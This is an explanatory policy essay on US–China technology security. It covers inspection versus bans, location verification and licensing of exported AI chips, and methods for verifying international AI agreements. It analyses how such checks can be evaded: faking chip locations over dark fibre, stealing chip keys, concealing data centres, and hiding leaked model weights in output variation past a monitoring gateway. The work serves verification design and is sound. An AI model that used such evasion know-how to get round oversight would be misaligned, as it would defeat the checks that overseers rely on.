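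The US Congress went further in its December 2025 defence law, which required the Pentagon to remove AI built by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer. The rule is based on who made the model, so it also covers copies on isolated computers.

The Czech exemption makes sense when the concern is data leaving the country, but it leaves users to deal with hidden behaviour. The American rule guards against both risks but blocks some harmless uses, such as offline translation. It is also harder to enforce, because an American startup can retrain a Chinese model and sell it under another name.

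### How China treats American technology

China has taken the same steps. In 2016 Microsoft opened a centre in Beijing where officials could examine its source code. In 2017 Microsoft announced a version of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, made with a state-owned partner. Officials could remove features, manage updates, control what data the system sent out and use their own encryption. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. This made it harder for the United States to spy on the data, though critics said it also made Chinese surveillance easier.

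Beijing has since moved towards replacement, as Britain did. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced that products from the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether inspectors found a flaw or Beijing was retaliating for American chip controls. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported on Chinese guidelines to phase Intel and AMD processors, as well as Windows, out of government computers. Regulators have also questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, which affects plans for conditional chip sales.

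China's worry is reasonable because American law can compel American companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies. But the British board named specific defects, so Huawei knew what to fix and operators knew what to check. A secret review gives a foreign company and its customers no such information.

### What inspection and bans cost

The British government expected the 35 percent cap to cost up to £1 billion and delay 5G by a year. The later purchase ban and removal order raised the total cost to as much as £2 billion and the total delay to two to three years, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure*. BT alone expected to spend about £500 million. A Vodafone executive told Data Center Dynamics that replacing equipment could take a mast off air for days and used money that would otherwise have gone to extending 5G.

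Inspection was far cheaper but provided less safety. If each of 40 inspectors cost £200,000 a year including equipment, which is only a guess, the centre would cost £8 million a year, and £1 billion would fund it for 125 years.

The choice therefore depends on how much more a ban reduces the risk of sabotage than the cap and inspection would. Suppose sabotage of the phone network would cost £20 billion. The extra £1 billion for full removal pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of sabotage over the life of the equipment by at least 5 more percentage points. If sabotage would cost £100 billion, 1 point is enough. Nobody knows these probabilities well, so officials can reasonably disagree.

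Bans also cause indirect harm. Jon Bateman warned in a report for the Carnegie Endowment that technology restrictions can hurt domestic industry, stop more activity than intended or fail to remove the threat. He also warned that a ban on Chinese products may prompt Beijing to widen its own trade barriers. Removing a supplier can also weaken a network by leaving it dependent on the few that remain. This is why the NCSC opposed an immediate ban on all new Huawei equipment.

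Inspection works better than a ban when a product changes slowly, its supplier cooperates and a replacement would be expensive. Britain's older Huawei equipment met these conditions fairly well for a time. A ban is better when a failure would be disastrous, when the product changes faster than inspectors can review it, or when a good substitute is cheap. Keeping DeepSeek's app off officials' phones is easy to justify because they can switch to another chatbot the same day.

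Whether to use a rival's open-weight model should depend on the task. A hospital could safely let an isolated Chinese model summarise published research, since a doctor can check the summary against the papers. Letting the same model write the software that controls drug doses would be unwise.

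## Selling AI chips under conditions that can be checked

The Huawei centre in Banbury protected a country that was buying foreign technology, but with AI chips the seller also wants protection. Nvidia earns money from Chinese customers, but the chips it sells them could also train models for China's armed forces. Unrestricted trade leaves that risk in place, while a ban gives up the sales and creates a market for smugglers. A middle course is to sell the chips on condition that the buyer accepts checks on where they are, who uses them or what they are used for.

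These checks tell the seller whether the buyer is following the terms of the sale. The buyer gives up some privacy, and also some independence, because the seller can refuse the next order if it dislikes the results.

### How signal delay shows where a chip is

Location verification means checking where a chip is. GPS is the obvious method, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out that a cheat can fake a GPS signal for about $200, and that satellite signals may not reach chips inside a data centre. Signal delay is harder to fake. A typical check has four steps:

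1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the round trip took.
4. Servers in other places repeat the test to narrow down the area where the chip could be.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* between the server and the chip can be no more than

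d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most about 1,000 km away. Its owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look more distant. The owner also can't make a distant chip look close by relaying the question through a computer near the server, because the signal still has to travel all the way to the chip and back.

Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore, which is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A chip on Hainan would need about 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, even over a perfectly straight cable. An answer within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the rest of mainland China.

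Verifying a chip's location is harder in Hanoi because the city is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to respond to a local server within about 1.3 milliseconds to prove that it was not in China. Data often take indirect routes and wait in queues, so an honest owner's chip could fail that test.

### Accuracy, cost and ways to cheat

IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are accurate to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method of calculation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

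Making the location test more precise can make it easier to cheat. A verifier can narrow the area where a chip could be by assuming that signals travel at the usual speed of internet traffic, which is well below the physical limit. But someone who leases dark fibre (spare cable that carries no other traffic) can beat that speed and make the chip look closer than it is. Relying only on the physical limit gives a larger but more trustworthy area.

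The owner can also easily take the chips offline, but a chip that stops responding could prompt an investigation. Stealing a chip's secret key would let another computer respond in its place, but a smuggler might have to extract a separate key from each of thousands of chips. A government with physical access to the chips might manage that.

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, not including the cost of investigating suspicious results.

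Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that uses server data and signal delay to judge whether chips are where they should be, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. It gave no date for the requirement, and a smuggler could also avoid it by buying through another kind of company.

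Measuring delay works much better for keeping chips out of China than for supervising chips sold there legally. If a Beijing internet company moved its chips to a military laboratory across the city, the delay would hardly change, and it would not change at all if the company left the chips in place and let the laboratory use them over the internet. The tool also relies on signed reports that, according to Voltgrid News, work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H200, which China may buy under licence, belongs to an older family.

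### Registries, inspections and checks on buyers

Other methods can fill some of these gaps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report for IAPS, describes checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. IAPS's earlier paper recommends combining delay checks with a chip registry, which is not among the checks in the 2026 report.

| Method | What the seller learns | What the buyer gives up | Main weakness |
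|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Rough location, almost in real time | Permission to contact each chip | Says little while chips are in transit or storage |
| Chip registry | Which chips should be where | Serial numbers and addresses | Depends on honest entries |
| Visit to the site | Which chips are in the building | Access to the building | Slow and expensive |
| Live video tour | Much the same as a visit | A view of the building | The owner can stage it or fake it with AI |
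| Ownership check before sale | Who really controls the buyer | Very little, since most records are public | Does not monitor the buyer afterwards |
| Comparison of declared use with the buyer's business | Whether the stated purpose is plausible | A statement of purpose | Cannot show what the chips compute |

A registry would record each chip's serial number, its buyer and the place where it is supposed to run. Mobile networks similarly check a phone's identity number against a list of stolen phones.

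With a registry, an inspector would need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a buyer has registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 of them. An inspector who asks to see 60 of the registered chips by serial number has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the inspector chooses the serial numbers on the day of the inspection and the buyer has no time to bring chips back.

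Avellar suggests combining the methods. Delay checks could run all the time, and an odd result could lead to a video tour or a visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, so exporters or independent auditors could do much of the checking. The United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

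Inspections in China also need Beijing's consent. Under a 2004 understanding, American officials visit Chinese buyers with the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce. Both governments might find an independent auditor easier to accept, since China would not have to admit American officials and the United States would not have to rely on the buyer's word.

### Easier rules for chips that are easier to check

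Export rules can reward checks on chips as well as require them. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes looser export limits for chips that better resist smuggling and misuse. The government would set the security goal, and chip companies would find the cheapest way to meet it.

Burga applied the idea to an exemption that let companies in many countries each import up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. A smuggler could set up several shell companies and use the exemption for each one. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 chips in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. Companies could have qualified after 60 days with location checks, and after ten months with features that slow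 a chip down when someone moves or misuses it.

There is a precedent in data security. In 2016, BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export rules if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies now all offer services that meet that standard, and advertise that they do.

The exemption that Burga wanted to change probably no longer exists, because it was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, most of which BIS formally withdrew in November 2026. The same principle would work with other limits, but Burga would not extend it to China or Russia, because a determined government could defeat the security features. Conditional controls of this kind would make sales to countries like Malaysia or Poland safer, while leaving the ban on selling the best chips to China in place.

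### The American rules in December 2026

#### The H200

The United States has nevertheless tried conditional sales to China. Before January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to sell China chips as powerful as the H200. A rule issued that month replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review, under several conditions:

- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before they go to China.
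- The exporter shows that American customers will not go short. Its shipments to China may not exceed half of what it sells to American customers, measured in processing power.
- The Chinese buyer shows that it screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use.

The chips also passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Of these conditions, only screening directly addresses misuse. The supply conditions protect American customers, and the tariff raises money but does not improve safety.

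Trade was slow to start. In *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, Stan (2026) reported the first deliveries in late August, seven months after the rule. On 17 November, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and had now stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from Chinese data centres.

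Three days later, Bessent made his remark about a "paucity of orders". Yet $2.4 billion would buy nearly 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price that Burga's figures imply for the older H100. The H200 costs more, so the true number was probably lower. Orders may have stopped after the first deliveries, or political pressure in Washington may have made the business too risky for Nvidia. In either case, the licensing policy remains in force but the sales have ended.

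#### Remote access

Location checks don't help when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, because the checks would correctly show the chips in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, BIS filed an interim rule to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the rule's main terms. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and also when a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

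Compute counts as significant above 12 million points on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Burga equates 26.9 million points with 1,700 H100 chips, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several buildings.

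Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements are open to challenge. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, even if there is no proof of where their chips are. This is the opposite of what Burga recommended, because a Malaysian company needs a licence even if its chips' location is verified every hour.

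The remote-access rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. Avellar suggested in July that cloud companies could compare customers' declared purposes with public records if the government regulated remote access. Cloud companies now have a reason to do so, but a Chinese company could still escape notice by renting through an intermediary with clean records.

#### The bills in Congress

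Three bills would write stricter controls into law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval supporters needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. None of the bills was law by 4 December, and the wording could still change.

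| Bill | What it would do | What a Chinese buyer could do to keep its supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Nothing for Blackwell; accept the terms of a licence for weaker chips, and hope that Congress does not block it |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad | Accept the checks, if the United States allows the sale at all |
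| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching rules | Very little |

The Chip Security Act is the only one of the three built around checks. As drafted, it would allow checks through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers makes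 Foster's account easier to believe.

### The dispute over the H20

China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips, and statements by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

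Nvidia denied the allegation. Its security chief, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would help hackers. He also rejected comparisons between such features and the one that finds a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to turn that on.

Fleet Intelligence met Reber's standard when customers could choose whether to use it. It is harder to defend on that ground now that Nvidia plans to require some customers to use it. The tool is still not a back door, since customers know about it and run it themselves, but a Chinese buyer has reason to ask what else Nvidia might later require.

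American proposals add to that worry. IAPS emphasises that delay checks would let owners make a claim about their chips and would not allow intrusive monitoring without the owners' cooperation. But its paper also discusses locking or slowing down chips in the wrong place, and Burga's proposal includes similar features. A Chinese official who read either could reasonably see location checks as a step towards a remote off switch.

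Engineers could design a chip that signs a random number but cannot be ordered to stop. Buyers would still want proof that the chip had no stop command. That would require the kind of code review that Britain carried out on Huawei's products, and reviewers would face the same difficulty in showing that the chip runs the code they reviewed.

### Whether checks drive buyers away

Opponents of tracking American chips argue that it will drive customers to other suppliers. China has domestic alternatives, and its government wants companies to use them. A rule meant to keep American chips under supervision could therefore reduce the number in China, and each lost sale would help fund a competitor.

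The H200 offers some inconclusive evidence on this point. China's purchases stopped even though Nvidia's signed location reports don't work on that chip. Beijing's push for self-reliance, the 25 percent tariff and frequent changes in American policy may have been enough to discourage buyers. The 2025 dispute also shows that talk of tracking can do damage before anyone builds it. Removing the checks might therefore win back few Chinese customers, while adding them would give Beijing another argument for buying Chinese chips.

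Supporters reply that buyers should compare checks with a ban. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing the company's chips are reaching China illegally. If BIS can't tell which chips smugglers have diverted, it tends to restrict whole countries. Its controls expanded from China and a few other countries in 2022 to all but 18 countries by early 2025. The licences it now requires for Singapore and four other countries follow the same pattern. Burga adds that broad bans push foreign companies to design their products without American parts.

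This is a strong argument for buyers in Singapore, because verifying that chips have not moved would weaken the case for restricting sales there. It is much weaker for Chinese buyers, because Congress may ban Blackwell sales to them for 18 months whatever checks they accept, and even Burga, who designed a system of rewards for secure chips, would exclude China from that system.

### Which side the conditions protect

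The conditions as they stand mainly enforce American policy. The United States learns more about China's computing power, and in return Chinese buyers get permission that Washington can withdraw at any time. China learns nothing new about American chips or data centres. Handing over the information could also be dangerous, because a registry of addresses would show an attacker where China's most valuable computers are. A location narrowed only to an area 20 miles across would be of little use to an attacker.

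Checks could still make both countries safer. If American officials could confirm that a group of chips belonged to a hospital or a car company, they would have less reason to assume that the Chinese army was using them. China would get better chips and have less reason to fear suddenly losing its supply.

For such an arrangement to work, Washington would also have to give something up. It could promise that buyers who pass their checks will keep their supply for a fixed period, and publish the grounds on which it would end a licence early. An auditor acceptable to both governments could hold the registry and report only violations. Chinese engineers could examine the location software, as Chinese officials once examined Microsoft's source code.

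The promise to supply chips would be the hardest part to make credible. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block a licence that the administration had already approved, no matter how good the buyer's record was.

Avellar sees export controls as a chance to test methods that governments may later need for international agreements on AI. China would have more reason to accept those methods if an agreement also applied them to chips in the United States.

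## Verifying an agreement on AI development

Checks on exported chips let the seller's country learn about the buyer's computers. An agreement to limit AI development would need checks in both directions, so American data centres would have to be as open to Chinese scrutiny as Chinese data centres are to American scrutiny. The two governments had agreed no such limits by early December 2026. Researchers have nevertheless worked out a good deal about how verification (checking that the parties keep to an agreement) could work for AI.

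### When cheating does not pay

A government tempted to break an agreement would gain something, G, by cheating and lose something, L, if the other side caught it. If p is the chance that the other side finds out in time to respond, cheating does not pay when

p × L > G

If a secret training run were worth 10 to the cheater and it would lose 40 if caught, the checks would have to catch more than one violation in four to deter it. If the run were worth 30, they would have to catch more than three in four. If it were worth more than 40, even perfect checks would not deter the cheater. People who expect advanced AI to bring lasting dominance should therefore doubt that verification alone could sustain an agreement. Those who expect a smaller advantage, as Fearon does, can accept less reliable checks.

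Early detection matters because a finished model is easy to copy and hard to take back. The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, describes its safeguards as a deterrent because they create a risk of early detection. It has also defined the "significant quantities" that inspectors must find, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Nobody has agreed on equivalent figures for AI. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days, an inspector who visits on one random day a year has about a one in four chance of arriving while it is under way.

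### When checks reveal too much

More inspection raises p, so it is puzzling that governments so rarely accept it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. For the first to keep its word,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k

Here S is what the two states save by not racing, and W is what the cheater would gain if its secret effort succeeded. The effort costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. The factor δ discounts later payoffs.

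If S is 20, W is 100, k is 2 and λ is 10 percent, and there is no discount, monitoring has to expose at least a third of unfinished efforts. If only λ changes, doubling to 20 percent, monitoring has to expose about 88 percent. The faster a secret project can succeed, the more closely it has to be monitored, which is discouraging for AI.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection did no harm, a deal would always be possible, because the inspected state could keep opening up until cheating became too risky. But inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. The inspected state has to reveal enough to reassure the other side, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

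Iraq obstructed weapons inspections in the 1990s because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It did so even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors.

The problem is worse when the item an agreement limits is small, looks civilian or sits next to other secrets. AI data centres look civilian and sit next to other secrets, which is why Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from an Oxford group, advise governments to keep AI computers away from other sensitive equipment so that later inspections would expose less. Either country could follow this advice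 now at little expense.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control possible. States that had expected deception then sometimes take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive checks. If that is right, it would help to have verification methods ready beforehand, since the opportunity may not last.

### Four claims to check

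The most detailed plan for AI comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Companies and governments would declare their large clusters and what they used them for. Inspectors would then check four claims:

1. The declared work happened as described.
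2. That work complies with the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres large enough to matter.

If all four claims are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. A cheater will look for the claim easiest to fake, so strong checks on three of them do little good if the check on the fourth is weak.

The declarations would include model parameters, training data and code, which no lab would hand to a rival. Baker and colleagues therefore propose sending them, encrypted, to a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The cluster could take in a large amount of information but release only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". This partly solves the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the inspectors learn whether a rule was kept without seeing the secret information used to check it.

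The cluster would check the first claim by repeating random pieces of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. If inspectors start from one copy and run the declared code on the declared data, they should get a model very close to the next copy. They can't expect an exact match because large AI computations vary slightly from run to run. Researchers are still working out how to tell that variation from fraud.

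### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues found six largely separate ways, which they call layers, to gather evidence on these four claims. Each layer could in principle cover all four by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Basic versions exist; secure ones need years | The inspected country owns the chips and may have made them |
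| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | Needs research; some could fit existing chips | The best taps need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals | Needs research; could fit existing chips | Gives only estimates |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations safely | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare answers | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
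| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | In use already | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

#### Evidence from the hardware

Chip features would reveal the most. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which can then record the chip's work and sign the record. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

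The chip has to be secure against tampering by its own owner, which is difficult. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features from leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Makers can't repair many hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips designed in America, and American inspectors would have to trust chips designed by Huawei. This is a larger version of the problem that defeated the Banbury centre.

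Some designs go further and make a chip refuse to run prohibited computations. The chip would then enforce the agreement as well as verify compliance, and Beijing's reaction to the H20 suggests that it would probably object. Baker and colleagues suggest that any such step should require the approval of several parties.

Taps and sensors avoid much of this because they are separate devices that both countries could design together. Each side could take apart random samples to check that nothing had been added. A tap copies some of the traffic between chips, and analysts check whether it fits the declared work. But the fastest connections are often built into the same package as the chips, so a tap further out captures less traffic. Sensors are simpler, but covering every chip would take millions of them. Using one for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.

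#### Evidence from people

The other three layers depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office guarded by the inspecting side, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informer. There they could look at parts of their employer's declaration and say whether it matched what they knew. Rewarding whistleblowers might help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them about $600 million in 2023.

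An engineer who tells a foreign government about a secret project would normally risk prison, so both countries would have to protect such whistleblowers by law. Even then, a government could restrict the project to a few trusted people, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Interviews have much the same weakness. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

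Intelligence agencies can monitor compliance without anyone's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them rather than from its own inspectors. But evidence from spying is hard to share with others, and an accused government can dismiss it as fabricated.

#### How much the layers add up to

If each of six independent layers had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is

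1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

That would satisfy the deterrence condition even when the gain is 30 and the loss 40, although no single layer would come close. The figure depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Whistleblowers and interviews could both fail because the team is small and loyal, and taps and sensors because someone has tampered with the building. If the six layers work only as well as four independent ones, the chance falls to 76 percent, which is barely enough.

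### Accounting for compute

Inspectors can check the third claim, that known data centres did no secret work, by auditing how the centres used their compute. They estimate how much work a cluster could have done, subtract what they have confirmed and ask about the rest.

Take a cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster performs

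20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Inspectors confirm declared work that explains 95 percent of the total. The other 5 percent is about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

If the agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, this gap looks harmless. To exceed that limit, a cheater would have to combine the unexplained computation from about 32 such clusters over one quarter, or eight clusters over a year, into a single training run.

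But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The table shows how this affects a fixed limit.

| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed for the same ability | Cluster-quarters of unexplained 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 32 |
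| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 5 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Fewer than 1 |

After two years, a negligible share of one cluster's compute would be enough to reach the same ability. The parties could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but they would then have to watch many more companies and measure more precisely. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given ability forever this way. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier, so that governments understand new abilities and have time to prepare defences before those abilities spread.

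Even the 5 percent is optimistic, because inspectors can't measure the 40 percent directly. Baker and colleagues report that actual use ranges from below 1 percent of a chip's capacity to around 90 percent, depending on the work and how well engineers set it up. If inspectors assume 40 percent when the engineers achieve 50, a fifth of the cluster's work can go unreported while the accounts still balance. If they assume 50 percent and an honest company manages only 40, a fifth of its chip time looks suspicious.

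Inspectors could favor the high figure and help honest but inefficient companies improve. They could also compare power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. Together, the two methods would reduce the error, but nobody has shown that they would reduce it to 5 percent.

A gap in the accounts is a reason to ask questions but is seldom proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first request an explanation, then investigate the site, then ask for closer monitoring or a temporary pause. Governments should be more willing to sign if they know they will get a chance to explain. But this also gives them time to hide evidence, so each step would need a short deadline.

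### Finding computers that nobody declared

The fourth claim may be the hardest to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well detection methods work as a hidden site gets smaller. It concludes that outsiders can usually find an undisguised site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment stands out on satellite images. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-chip site fits in a shipping container.

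This rests on a single study of satellite images, as they point out, and intelligence agencies may detect more. But a government that works at concealment may also hide more, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much this matters again depends on algorithmic efficiency. Under the assumptions used above, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became six times as efficient in a year, the same chips could match the results of that run in 48 days. After a second year of equal progress, 1,000 chips could do so in 80 days, and satellites are of little use for detecting a cluster that small.

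Koopmanschap and Barten trust tracking chips more than searching for the buildings that house them, as do Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Because so few companies make advanced chips and their memory, inspectors could count the chips at the factory, then track them with registries and location checks like those proposed for exports.

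A registry would cover new chips but not those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers using public sources could trace 15.7 million to their owners. They expect more work could trace many of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for. Every year without a registry adds to the number of chips a later agreement would have to find.

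### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A secret training run is of little use if its results can't leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) starts from this idea and proposes a gateway for all the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world.

The gateway turns each batch of data into a digital fingerprint and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick fingerprints at random and ask the operator to send the matching data to a trusted cluster. The cluster checks that the data matches the fingerprint and that the declared work would have produced that data.

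Inspectors need relatively few of these checks. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of how much data passes through the gateway.

An American-made gateway might leak secrets to Washington, and a Chinese-made one might help Beijing cheat. The design by Cankaya and colleagues therefore does not require a processor that both countries trust. It uses simple optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. When the gateway needs random numbers, both countries contribute to them, and neither can choose the result.

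The design still leaves a serious gap, because AI models' answers vary slightly for innocent reasons and an operator could hide information in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator of a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the models' answers exactly repeatable would largely close this gap, and some developers have made progress on that. The gateway also would not stop data from leaving through a second cable or a radio transmitter, so guards and cameras would have to watch the rest of the building. And it could not stop a government from using a secret model inside the same data centre.

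Nobody has yet built the full device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration in a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time.

### How soon the checks could be ready

Four groups have compared many of the same methods and differ somewhat on what to do first. One of them, Wasil and colleagues, published *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* in 2024.

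| Proposal | Emphasis | What could start soon | What needs longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspections, satellites, financial and other intelligence | Inspections, after some more research | The proposal relies little on new hardware |
| Scher and Thiergart | Locating chips, ruling out large training runs, proving that test results are genuine | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | One add-on device in under two years; most other methods need years |
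| Harack and colleagues | Confidential checks in a neutral data centre | Pooling resources; sharing knowledge or chips, within political limits | Rules on what data centres compute, after up to five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers that back each other up | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Hardware layers, with no date |

They agree that human inspectors can start work before verification technology is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart add that more access can often make up for missing technology, since an inspector who is allowed to walk through a data centre and look at the code has less need for advanced sensors.

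That is true technically, but Coe and Vaynman found that governments refuse access. The simplest checks are available now, but they reveal the most. Both governments might prefer checks that reveal less, but those don't exist yet.

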